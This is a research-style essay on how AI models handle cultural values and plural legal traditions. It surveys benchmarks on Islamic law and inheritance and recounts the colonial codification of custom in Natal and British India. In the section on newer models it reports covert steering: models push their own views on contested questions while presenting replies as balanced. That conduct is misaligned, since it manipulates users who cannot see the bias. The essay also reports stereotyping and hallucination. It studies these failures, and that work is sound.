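Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how information about a user's social groups changes a model's answers. For each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, they asked seven models to answer 55 of the survey's questions, first without any information about the respondent and then with the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. With this profile, the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the respondent's own rose slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the middle of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers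 were. Answers from another member of the same group would have been closer about half the time.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. More charitably, the middle of a group is a sensible guess about a stranger when the group is all you know. Either way, a woman who wants to leave her marriage gains little from a good guess about women of her age and education. When the same facts came out gradually in a conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%, so a model may do better when it learns about a user through conversation than when it is given a label. The problem also affects pluralistic alignment, the effort to design AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of a single averaged set. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) had already warned that this work often sorts people into fixed groups and risks smoothing out their differences.

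Nationality is only a rough guide to a person's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement with the models as fifteen social characteristics combined, including income, education and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained considerably more. Agreement was highest among richer and better-educated people. Wightman and colleagues also describe an unsettled dispute among survey researchers, some of whom think values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. The study did not cover Africa or India, but the Valoyi, the Gonds and the Embera-Chamí are all small parts of their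 countries' populations, so national survey results would barely reflect their values.

Asking the models themselves survey questions is also unreliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested twelve models and found that in 42% of valid model-question pairs, noise from the measuring method was larger than the cultural difference between models. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics altogether as a way to assess whether a model suits a culture.

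That goes too far for an adviser. If most people in a woman's town condemn divorce, she needs to know, because their disapproval affects who will rent her a room or look after her children. She can use the survey to anticipate their reaction, but it isn't a reason to stay married.

### Picking one answer out of ten

Rahman and Salam (2026) avoided survey averages in *CCD-Bench* by making models choose between answers to dilemmas. The benchmark, which first appeared in October 2025, has 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other everyday subjects. OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten one-sentence answers to each dilemma, one for each of ten groups of societies identified by GLOBE, a research project on culture and leadership in 62 societies. The answers did not mention the culture they were meant to represent. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, and the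 order rotated so that every culture's answer appeared equally often in each position. Seventeen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, then picked an answer and justified it.

A model with no preference would choose each culture 10% of the time. Averaged over the seventeen models, the results were:

| Cultural group | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
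| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All seventeen models chose the Nordic answer more often than any other, with shares ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic share was highest on family questions, at 23.9%.

Rahman and Salam conclude that the models have a Western-centred outlook. The Nordic lead is too consistent to be an accident, but "Western" doesn't quite describe a ranking in which the sub-Saharan answer came third, just ahead of the Anglo one. The models may instead favour advice that sounds cooperative and plans ahead. That would fit the models' justifications, which often included loyalty to family or group (38.2%), performance (37.1%) and the future (35.0%), but included equality between the sexes only 5.7% of the time, even though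 many of the dilemmas were about families.

CCD-Bench is also limited because the models were choosing between o3's ideas of what each culture would advise. One sentence represented all of sub-Saharan Africa, where Alice and her in-laws would give different answers. All the prompts were in English and gave no nationality for the person with the dilemma. CCD-Bench therefore measures what these models preferred when nothing pointed to a particular culture, as when a Nigerian types a question in English without mentioning Nigeria.

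### When the user wants to follow the custom

In the audit, custom is mostly an obstacle to what the user wants. But many people want to do what their family expects and need help doing it with too little money, time or space.

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in August 2026. One of its simulated users is a young Chinese Singaporean woman whose mother has died. She must hold the seventh-day rites in a small flat while working night shifts, and wants to know which relatives could take over which parts. Another is a Malaysian Chinese father who needs a hotel to agree in writing to a morning tea ceremony before his child's wedding, although incense may break its fire rules. Telling these users they can skip their ceremonies would be useless to them.

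The test works as follows:

1. The researchers combine a situation with one of 58 identities from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia, and draw on a collection of local customs and taboos.
2. GPT-5 mini plays the user and reveals the circumstances over several turns, without stating the taboos outright.
3. The model under test sees only the conversation and has to work out what matters.
4. GPT-5 mini, now as judge, sees the hidden taboos and aims. It scores helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and records whether the advice broke any taboo or safety rule.

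Each of 18 models completed 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language. The average score was 3.73, and 81.2% of conversations broke no taboo or safety rule. GPT-5 mini had the highest score (4.28), while GPT-5.4 had the highest share of violation-free conversations (91.0%). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.51, with 77.9% of its conversations violation-free, and Mistral Small 2603 came last, with a score of 3.25 and 68.4% violation-free.

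GPT-5 mini scored highest on a test in which it also played the user and marked the answers. Tan and colleagues compared its marks with those of 42 people from the relevant regions, and 90.1% were within one point, a slightly higher rate of agreement than the people had with one another. But one point is a lot on a five-point scale, and the people rated conversations in which the assistant had been given the hidden information, so they were not checking quite the same task. The ranking of models with similar scores means little, but the gap between the best and worst models is probably real.

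Scores for GPT-5 mini were systematically lower for some minorities within these countries, such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims, but the spread between identities was only 0.165 points, too small for a single user to notice. The more important limit for customary disputes is that the hidden aims treat the custom as something to respect. They include taboos against wearing red at a funeral or sticking chopsticks upright in rice, and nobody loses a home when these are followed. A model could score very well here and still fail to give useful advice to a widow whose in-laws invoke a custom to take her field.

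### What changes when users say who they are

In Jeripity Venkata's audit, naming the user's country affected all three models. When the prompt was already in the user's language, adding "I am from India" or its equivalent lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.74 on a five-point scale, towards the collectivist end. Language mattered less, and its effect differed between models. With the country named in both cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more collectivist in the user's own language than in English (by 0.144 points), while Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more individualist (by 0.139). For GPT-5.4, the difference of 0.094 was not statistically significant. These differences are small, and because three models were tested, either of the first two could be due to chance. The audit also used Google Translate for the prompts, which may have changed their tone.

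A chatbot may give different advice when it answers in a user's native language than when it is told to pose as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about friends, partners, colleagues and family. In one condition, the models answered in a language such as Korean, and the researchers translated the replies into English. In the other, they answered in English as, for example, a "native Korean speaker". Posing as a native speaker made the advice warmer in wording but less concrete and less attentive to the relationship. It also made the models more likely to recommend confrontation when they had to choose a course of action. One question concerned a boyfriend who says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback. GPT-5.5 looked for a gentle way to raise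 the issue when it answered in Korean, but told him to take responsibility when it posed as a Korean speaker in English.

The questions came from an English-language internet forum, and Won and Hu did not ask Koreans which answer was better. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli found in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026) that changing the language changed a model's moral judgements but did not reproduce the moral differences between nations. A chatbot that answers a Zulu speaker in Zulu may therefore not reflect Zulu views, let alone the speaker's own.

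A name alone may change a chatbot's answer. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a small South African study, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue stories about people with different names. In the stories, "Nompilo Tshuma" woke up in a poor area, sustained by her family's sacrifices, while "Schalk" had a bursary and a plan. These were stories, not advice, but a similar assumption in a conversation about inheritance could lead a model to bring up family duty before the user mentions it.

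People disagree about whether it helps them when a chatbot adjusts its advice to their identity. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic participants looked at how a model's advice became more cautious when users disclosed autism. One participant objected that it amounted to "Hold back, blend in, conceal", while another was grateful not to be pushed towards burnout. A woman who mentions that she is Tsonga might likewise want advice that takes her family seriously, or she might only be explaining why her husband's relatives are involved, and the mention alone doesn't show which.

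### Newer models and their own opinions

By November 2026, researchers had tested a later generation of models, though not across cultures. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions about moral dilemmas, social conventions, public policy and other subjects to six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6. The researchers first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it for advice as a user who leaned towards one side, and again as a user who leaned towards the other.

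Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, where +4 means the reply strongly backs the side the model had chosen. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user agrees with the model and +1 when the user disagrees. The average, +2, measures how strongly the model's own opinion influences its replies. Half the difference, 1, measures how far the model follows the user. A model that only followed the user would score +4 and −4, which gives an average of zero.

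The model's own opinion influenced its replies most on moral dilemmas and least on public policy. When users said that somebody had asked them the question, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had chosen the other side, and 16% if it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own. When users asked about their own decision, Claude Sonnet 5 stated a view as its own in half of its replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 18% and Grok 4.6 in 2%.

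Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, a term that fits some of the models better than others. Grok 4.6 nearly always gave a verdict, which a user can recognise as a recommendation even without an "I think". Steering is harder to spot in a reply that seems to weigh both sides but makes one look worse. A woman deciding whether to accept her family's choice of husband could read such a reply as a neutral summary, and she would not see what the same model tells a woman who leans the other way.

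There is little evidence of what users in these communities think of the advice. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), an analysis of 238 prompts, found that Indian users confided in ChatGPT about health, relationships and life decisions while acknowledging that it did not fully understand their culture. Some mentioned the cost of therapy, so they may have been choosing between ChatGPT and no help. Their continued use shows that they found ChatGPT worth consulting, but not whether they followed its advice or how their families reacted. A better study would let people who live under customary law ask about their own disputes, compare several answers, and report some months later what happened when they acted on one.

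## How well do AI systems know plural legal traditions?

A chatbot that favours neither the individual nor the family can still misstate the law that applies to a woman. Researchers have best measured AI systems' knowledge of legal traditions for Islamic law, because jurists have recorded their rulings and disagreements for more than 1,200 years. Researchers can check a model's answers against these texts, which is rarely possible with village custom.

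### Why one question has several right answers

Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i or Hanbali. The schools accept one another as valid and share the same scripture, but they derive rules from it by different methods. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone who has died elsewhere. The Prophet Muhammad once said such a prayer for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, after whom two of the schools are named, held that this was a privilege of the Prophet's that other Muslims should not copy. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal allowed the prayer, replying that anyone who calls it a privilege has to prove it. Both sides accepted the story but disagreed about who had to prove what, as the Indian courts did over Dhaiya's inheritance.

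Family law has similar splits. Hanafi jurists let an adult woman contract her own marriage, while the other three Sunni schools generally require her guardian to contract it for her. A model that gives a Maliki woman the Hanafi rule misadvises her, even though it describes Islamic law accurately.

### Seven schools and nine models

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, February 2026) is a test that covers the four Sunni schools above and the Zahiri, Zaydi and Twelver Shi'i schools. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 legal texts and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the team developed into 718 test items of thirteen kinds.

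Nine models took the test in English without access to the texts: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's o3 model marked the answers against the key. Two experts separately marked 140 of the answers, and their marks mostly matched o3's and each other's.

GPT-5 did best. When the prompt included sample questions and answers, it answered 67.65% of questions fully correctly and hallucinated on 21.25%. "Hallucinated" here covers every incorrect answer, as well as partly correct answers with invented content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind (65.63% correct, 19.18% hallucinated), and Llama 3.1 8B came last (30.96% correct).

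GPT-5's 67.65% is the average of its scores on thirteen tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. Counting every question equally raises its score to 77%, but that overstates its knowledge, because the 267 questions are only about whether a particular book discusses a particular topic. Even Llama 3.1 8B got 97.75% of those right, probably because the answer was nearly always yes.

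The scores for individual tasks are more useful:

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a book discusses a topic | 267 | 93.6% | 90.6% |
| Say which other jurists an author cites on a point | 83 | 47.0% | 34.9% |
| List the conditions for a valid contract | 34 | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| Apply an article of a legal code | 57 | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| Explain the reason for a rule | 63 | 77.8% | 74.6% |
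| Connect a rule to a general legal maxim | 17 | 70.6% | 76.5% |

Both models explained the law better than they recited it. In a *salam* contract, the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. When asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions for this contract, as given in an eleventh-century manual, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed two that were not in the answer key, that the goods be available and that the contract name the place of delivery. But its explanation of why the same manual forbids selling one debt for another was fully correct.

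Elmahjub and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A model can construct a reason from principles that recur in much Islamic writing, such as the dislike of usury and uncertainty. A list of conditions has to match one passage, and a model that never learned the passage makes up something plausible. The team had deliberately favoured texts that people discuss less online. Sample answers in the prompt made little difference for most models, since the samples could not replace a book missing from the training data.

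The marking probably widens the gap, because an explanation can earn full marks in many wordings, while one extra item makes a list wrong. The answer key may also be too narrow. Hanafi jurists commonly require the contract to name a place of delivery if the goods are costly to move, so one of Claude's "invented" conditions may have been correct.

Even so, people often need exact recall. A divorced woman may need to know how long her waiting period lasts, not only why waiting periods exist. Responses acknowledging a lack of knowledge were also rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of declining to answer, at only 3.66%.

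### Questions with a mistake built in

Of the 718 items, 51 contain a false premise. In one, the premise is that a marriage is invalid unless four free, adult, sane Muslim men witness it, and the question is what happens if only three are there. Sunni jurists generally require two witnesses, so a good answer corrects the number instead of explaining why three are not enough.

When the prompt included sample answers, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the most false premises (44 of 51), followed by Llama 3.1 8B (37), DeepSeek R1 (31), Qwen3 (24), Llama 4 Maverick (21), Grok-4 (13) and GPT-5 (9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four each. According to the paper's abstract, six models accepted more than 40%, but its detailed results show five.

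Only six of the 51 items misstate a legal rule. The rest attribute a book to the wrong author, school or century, so they show little about how often a model would accept a false claim about marriage. False claims about custom are even harder to catch, because the model may have no book to check them against. For example, Alice's brother-in-law might ask how to move her off the field, "since our custom gives a widow nothing", which treats the disputed rule as settled.

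### Which school, and in which language?

Atif and colleagues built a test, FiqhQA, from an Arabic encyclopedia of Islamic law. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship but some about marriage and divorce. They asked the models each question in Arabic and in English for each of the four Sunni schools, 960 prompts in all. The models had to answer in their own words.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, but its score varied by school: 56% for Hanafi law, 49% for Hanbali, 41% for Shafi'i and 37% for Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web holds more Hanafi material. In Arabic, the language of the source, GPT-4o's overall score fell to 28%.

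The Arabic result is less bad than it looks, because completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, and most of the change was from fully to partly correct. An answer could lose its full mark for adding relevant detail that the question didn't ask for, so GPT-4o may have been wordier in Arabic as well as less accurate. The human markers also agreed with each other less in Arabic.

The effect of telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure varied widely by model and language. Under the milder of two such instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% of them wrong. This part of the study used only 48 questions in each language.

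*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models between December 2025 and March 2026 with multiple-choice questions in Arabic. On Sunni law, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1%, GPT-5.2 85.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 72.7%. The older GPT-4o scored 78.5% on the same test, so the rise from 28% to 89% in a year does not mean that models improved that much. The two tests use different questions, but recognising the right ruling among four is clearly much easier than stating it unprompted.

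The same test includes 800 questions where all four options are correct, each according to a different school. The questions don't name a school, so a model's answers show which one it favors by default. A model that favored none would choose each school's answer about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time.

Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a preference too strong to attribute to chance after correcting for the 26 models tested. But their figures are inconsistent. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a chi-squared value of 16.06, which measures how far its choices depart from an even split. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer in 35.6% of 800 questions, its value would be at least 48. The strength of any one model's preference is therefore uncertain. Still, a Maliki who doesn't name her school may receive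 a Hanbali ruling with no hint that her own school's ruling differs.

Early chatbots made a cruder version of this mistake. In 2023 Ryan and Hardie of the Open University in Britain, in *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, put six everyday legal problems to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard. They were looking for English law but didn't name a country. In May, around half of the queries produced answers based on American law. By October this was less common, and both versions of ChatGPT said that the law depended on where the user lived. However, the October questions covered new subjects (a noisy neighbour, an online purchase and child maintenance), which may explain part of the improvement.

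Companies have since replaced all four of those tools, so the 2023 figures don't describe current tools. But even a chatbot that always establishes the user's country needs more information to identify the relevant law. India, for example, has several family laws, and a Muslim user there may follow the Hanafi school or, as many do in Kerala, the Shafi'i.

### When the answer can be calculated

Inheritance is the part of Islamic law that most resembles arithmetic, because many relatives have fixed shares. Suppose a man leaves Rs 1,200,000, his mother and one daughter, and no other heirs:

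1. The mother's share is one sixth, or Rs 200,000. The daughter's is one half, or Rs 600,000.
2. That leaves Rs 400,000, and there is no other relative to take it.
3. The two women divide the remainder in proportion to their shares, which is 1 to 3. The mother gets another Rs 100,000 and the daughter another Rs 300,000.
4. The mother ends up with Rs 300,000, a quarter of the estate, and the daughter with Rs 900,000.

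Sometimes the shares add up to more than the whole estate. If a woman dies leaving a husband, a mother and two sisters, the husband is due one half, the mother one sixth and the sisters two thirds between them, which comes to eight sixths. Each share then shrinks by a quarter, so the husband gets three eighths, the mother one eighth and the sisters one half between them.

QIAS, a 2025 research competition, tested models on Islamic inheritance cases with multiple-choice questions. A second part, described in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), covered general Islamic knowledge. In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, AlDahoul (2025) combined the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by vote. This method reached an accuracy of up to 92.7% on the inheritance questions and took third place.

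But a model can choose the right option for the wrong reasons, so *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,500 cases in which a model has to name the heirs, exclude relatives displaced by closer ones, and calculate every share. The scoring gives credit for each stage. One commercial model scored about 90%, while every open-source model tested scored below 50%. Only five of the 500 test cases involve a leftover sum like the Rs 400,000 above, so the 90% score is weak evidence that the commercial model can handle one.

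Even here, the right answer can depend on the school of law. Bouchekif and colleagues follow the majority opinion, but classical Maliki jurists sent the leftover money to the public treasury, which would leave the daughter with Rs 600,000. A model that has learned only the majority rule would give everyone the higher figure.

The researchers used an ordinary online inheritance calculator to work out the shares, which suggests that a language model could list the heirs from a family's story and leave the sums to the calculator. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes a system that goes partway towards this. It retrieves sources for the model and then checks the output using fixed rules. But a calculator cannot determine who the heirs are. Whether a man left one wife or two must be settled first, and in Mayelane's case that question went to the Constitutional Court.

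### Custom without an answer key

MizanQA comes closest to covering custom among the tests that Elmahjub and colleagues compare with their own. It has about 1,700 multiple-choice questions on Moroccan law, which is mainly Maliki with some customary and civil elements. But the questions come from legal exams, so they only test knowledge of the custom that examiners recognise. A high score would not show that a model can correctly describe how families in a particular Moroccan valley divide their land.

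A test of living custom would also need an answer key, which would be hard to write when people disagree about the custom, as the nine witnesses in Mayelane did. One way around this, suggested by the questions with four valid answers, would be to offer a model Tsonga, Swati, Bapedi and Zulu versions of a rule, each correct in its own community, and see which it chooses when the question names no community. This would show whether "African customary law" in a model's answers means the custom of one well-documented group. The test would take a long time to prepare because researchers would have to establish each version by talking to people, and members of the same community might still disagree.

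South Africa's justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi (2026), told a conference on AI and law on 9 July 2026 that African archives, languages and "cultural nuance" are missing from the AI systems people now use in law and other fields (*Remarks by the Minister of Justice and Constitutional Development*). She expected AI to make legal help much cheaper, but asked whether a country that relied on systems that lack knowledge of its history might be "increasing access to injustice".

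Kubayi offered no measurements and did not mention customary law, though her point applies especially to it. More data would help with languages, but it would help less with custom if it came mainly from archives, which preserve the official version.

### What looking things up can and cannot fix

Many AI systems now retrieve documents before they answer, which should help most with material they recall poorly. IslamicMMLU tested one such system, Fanar-Sadiq, made in Qatar. It scored 94.4% on questions about the text of the Quran, while Fanar, a model from the same developers, scored 56.9%. The gap was much smaller on law, at 77.4% against 74.5%. The two systems may differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because finding a verse is simpler than working out which of several rulings answers a question.

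Commercial legal research tools have also hallucinated. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI tool in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Those figures are old, and they concern American law, which has far better databases than any customary system.

Retrieval can also return a page that is wrong. In VVC v JRM, South Africa's Constitutional Court found a couple's property contract invalid because they had signed it after their customary wedding. The Citizen's *ConCourt rules post-customary marriage antenuptial contracts are valid* states the opposite in its headline and opening sentence. A wife who asks an AI about such a contract may be deciding whether to claim half of the couple's property, and a system that retrieved this article could wrongly tell her that she had signed away her share.

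The judges refused to strike down the section of the statute that mentions these contracts, so a hurried reader could mistakenly conclude that the contracts also remained valid. Further down, The Citizen quotes the Court's explanation that the section does not let couples change their property system without a judge. A model would miss this conflict if it relied on the headline and first lines, but could notice it by reading the whole article carefully.

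An AI system could give wrong advice even if it retrieved only official documents. The media summary from the Constitutional Court of South Africa states that this couple's contract would have been valid on the dissenting judges' reasoning. Retrieval systems often split pages into short passages, and that passage, read alone, looks like legal authority for the losing view. The summary also states that it does not bind the Court, so a careful adviser would read the judgment itself.

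Designers can deal with much of this by ranking a court above a newspaper and a majority opinion above a dissent. But there is no agreed ranking for the competing accounts of custom in Alice's clan, so whoever tells the system which account to trust largely decides who keeps the field.

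## Does writing custom down for a machine change it?

A designer who wants an AI to know the custom of Alice's clan could ask the clan to write it down. Colonial governments in India and Africa tried to write down custom from the 1770s onwards, and their records are the best evidence of what can go wrong.

### The Natal Code

Britain annexed Natal, now part of the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, in 1843. Magistrates there had to apply African custom unless they found it repugnant to "the general principles of humanity", but most knew it only sketchily. According to Bennett and Pillay's *The Natal and KwaZulu Codes*, a commission set up by the government in 1852 found that magistrates were applying different versions of custom according to their own ideas. Africans had noticed the contradictions. The commission recommended a written digest of custom.

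Theophilus Shepstone, the official in charge of African affairs in Natal, delayed codifying custom for more than twenty years because he thought a code would make it artificially rigid. The legislature forced him to begin in 1875. The early drafts had little to do with how people lived, and few of the legislators who amended them knew anything about custom. The Code became law in 1891, and courts applied it to all Africans in Natal, including Sotho families who had settled there. Judges kept citing it and stopped recognising local customs that differed from it, and a single set of rules became "Zulu" law.

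A 1929 dispute shows how the Code worked against a newer custom. McClendon reconstructs it from court records in *'A Dangerous Doctrine'*. Nyovana Mazibuko worked in Johannesburg and sent money home to his twin brother, Kula, to buy cattle. When Nyovana died without an heir, the eldest brother, Dhlozi, claimed his 38 cattle and 18 goats. Kula replied that by custom twins were one person, so the survivor kept everything. The family had acted on this idea at the funeral by burying Kula's belongings with Nyovana and giving Nyovana's to Kula. Chief Peni Mabaso ruled for Kula, and Dhlozi was the only witness who disputed the custom.

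Dhlozi appealed to the white Native Commissioner. Kula and the chief both told the court that in the old days people had killed one of each pair of twins, which implied that inheritance between twins was newer. Because of that admission, the commissioner ruled against Kula. He found that the custom had arisen only in the past fifty or sixty years, whereas inheritance by the eldest son went back to "time immemorial" and was written in the Code. The appeal court agreed, calling it "a dangerous doctrine" to let a modern local development displace a rule in the Code. It cited Venda and Tsonga practices as evidence of what Africans in general thought about twins.

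The judges accepted that people in the district now followed the twin custom, so better evidence of current practice would not have helped Kula. He needed a court that would let a community change its law, as the Constitutional Court did in Shilubana almost eighty years later.

From 1927 officials could amend the Code by proclamation, and they revised it in 1932, 1967 and 1987. But families could no longer change the law by living differently, which is how custom usually changes. In 2008 the Constitutional Court struck out property rules from this Code and its KwaZulu counterpart in a case brought by Elizabeth Gumede.

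### Hindu and Muhammadan law

The British in India began by taking the law from books. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the East India Company, set up courts in 1772. In disputes over marriage, inheritance and caste, these courts applied "the laws of the Koran" to Muslims and the laws of the Shasters, or Hindu sacred texts, to Hindus. Scholars called pandits advised the British judges on Hindu law, and scholars called maulavis advised them on Muslim law.

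The judges wanted a text they could read themselves. According to The Wire's *A Code of Gentoo Laws*, eleven Brahmans began compiling a Hindu digest in Calcutta in May 1773 and finished by early 1775. No European in the city knew Sanskrit. As Cohn explains in *Law and the Colonial State in India*, a Bengali Muslim discussed the passages in Bengali with one of the pandits and put them into Persian, and a young official translated the Persian into English. A judge who consulted the published code was therefore reading the opinions of eleven high-caste men after three stages of translation.

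The judge and scholar William Jones found this code defective. He also distrusted the pandits and blamed their disagreements on ignorance or dishonesty. He started a new digest, which Henry Colebrooke finished translating after Jones died in 1794. Colebrooke took the disagreements more seriously but sorted them into regional "schools" with fixed doctrines, apparently by analogy with the schools of Muslim law. In 1864 the government abolished the posts of the court scholars. By then judges were relying on earlier judgments, and Hindu law had become a kind of English case law.

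*Islamic Law and the Colonial Encounter in British India* (Anderson 1996) describes a similar process for Muslims. A judge would send a maulavi a hypothetical question, often without the relevant details of the case, and then apply the abstract answer to the parties. A woman who asks a chatbot about "Muslim inheritance law" without giving her school or her family's history may likewise get an abstract answer that doesn't account for the details of her case.

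The books contained errors and simplified the law. Translators put the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, into Persian and then English. Scholars corrected errors in the Persian version in 1807, but nobody corrected the English version, which British judges used. In 1825 W. H. MacNaghten published a digest that gave one rule where the jurists had disagreed, and later textbooks followed the same model. Officials who began surveying village customs in the Punjab in the 1870s were mainly collecting revenue. They wanted to know who would inherit the land, a question too simple to capture the mutual duties that went with it.

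Even so, the books did not make the courts uniform. Islamic Law Blog's *A Few Concluding Remarks on Anglo-Muhammadan Law* (2020) finds that in Allahabad alone, some judges applied Anglo-Muhammadan law directly, some followed precedent, and others disregarded it. The effect on daily life is harder to judge, because people settled most disputes locally. Anderson also warns against giving colonial law too much credit for the spread of a stricter, text-based Islam, since Muslim scholars were rereading the classical texts for their own reasons. Some of them campaigned for the 1937 Act that replaced many local customs with Muslim personal law. Yet Anderson thinks the law they asked for already reflected the version British courts had shaped.

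### Who made customary law?

The legal historian Martin Chanock (1985) studied the same problem in colonial Malawi and Zambia in *Law, Custom and Social Order*. The argument, as McClendon applies it to Natal, runs roughly as follows:

1. Wage labour and migration weakened the control of chiefs and older men over women and young people.
2. Colonial officials wanted a stable countryside and needed chiefs to collect taxes and recruit workers.
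3. Both groups therefore gained from an account of custom that gave senior men more authority.
4. Officials, chiefs and elders produced such an account together, and courts enforced it as ancient law.

Other historians think this account overstates the power of colonial governments. *Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003), a survey of the debate, argues that people kept reinterpreting tradition for themselves. Chiefs also had to look after their communities or lose the legitimacy that made them useful to officials.

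The Mazibuko case partly supports both sides. Chief Peni defended a new custom against the official one, which Chanock's argument would not lead us to expect of a chief. Dhlozi, an African farm tenant, successfully used the Code against his own chief in the colonial court, so Africans could use these courts for their own ends. But Dhlozi won by invoking the written rule, while Kula, who needed the court to recognise a different rule, lost. The critics are probably right that colonial law never controlled how people lived. Chanock's argument is more convincing about what the courts wrote down, which is what an AI learns from.

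### The feedback argument

The worry about AI is that it could repeat this history on a larger scale. The argument has six steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Language models learn mostly from text | This is how developers build them |
| Text about custom favours official law and the people whom officials consulted | Strong for Natal and British India, and likely wherever colonial courts kept the records |
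| Models repeat that version | Plausible, since GPT-4o did better on Hanafi than on Maliki law, but that test did not cover village custom |
| People and courts rely on the answers | People ask AI legal questions, and some courts use it for research and drafting, but asking is not the same as acting on the answer |
| Families change what they do to match the answers | Conjecture for AI, and disputed even for colonial codes |
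| People publish the answers, and later models learn from them | Possible, but conjecture where custom is concerned |

The most important question is whether a machine's answers change how people behave. In a 1992 case about carrying traditional weapons, which Bennett and Pillay cite, Justice Didcott reasoned that a century of prohibition under the Natal Code "must have tended to suppress the tradition". This was an inference, and the Code, unlike a machine's answers, was enforced by police. Many South African widows were also keeping their husbands' land before Bhe, although the official rule gave it to a male heir, which suggests that people do not always follow the official version of custom.

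How much an AI changes a custom by misstating it depends on how many families follow the AI's answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 families in a district let widows keep the land, and that an AI tells users custom forbids it. If a fifth of those 60 families consult the AI when a man dies, and half of those follow its answer, 6 families change and 54 still let widows keep the land. If the same proportion changes in each of the next two generations, about 44 still do. If only 1% of these families follow the AI in each generation, more than 58 still do after three generations. An AI that overstates widows' rights could have the opposite effect, by persuading some families to let them keep the land.

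Unlike the Natal Code, a chatbot's answer binds nobody and may vary from one conversation to the next, so it is less likely to become a fixed rule. But anyone could read the Code and argue for its repeal, while Alice's relatives cannot read a model's account of their custom as a single document. A new version of the model may also change that account without anyone in the clan knowing. An AI's account is most like colonial law when a judge uses it in a ruling, because other courts may then cite the ruling.

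### What people lose when nobody writes custom down

Dhlozi had a fair complaint too. He said the chief had decided the case under "the old Zulu custom which I am ignorant of myself". A person who doesn't know the rule cannot tell whether a chief is applying it or making it up. Colombia's Constitutional Court had the same concern when it required Indigenous authorities to follow existing rules, so that people could foresee their punishment.

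A record can also help people who are absent when elders state the custom, including women the elders don't invite and migrants in the city. It can also supply proof. In Dhaiya's case, three Gond witnesses said that daughters could inherit, but none could name a woman who had. With a dated list of daughters who had received land, her children might have won their share in the first court.

Refusing to record a custom also won't stop an AI from describing it. The old codes and judgments are already in libraries and online, so a community that writes nothing may leave them as the model's only source.

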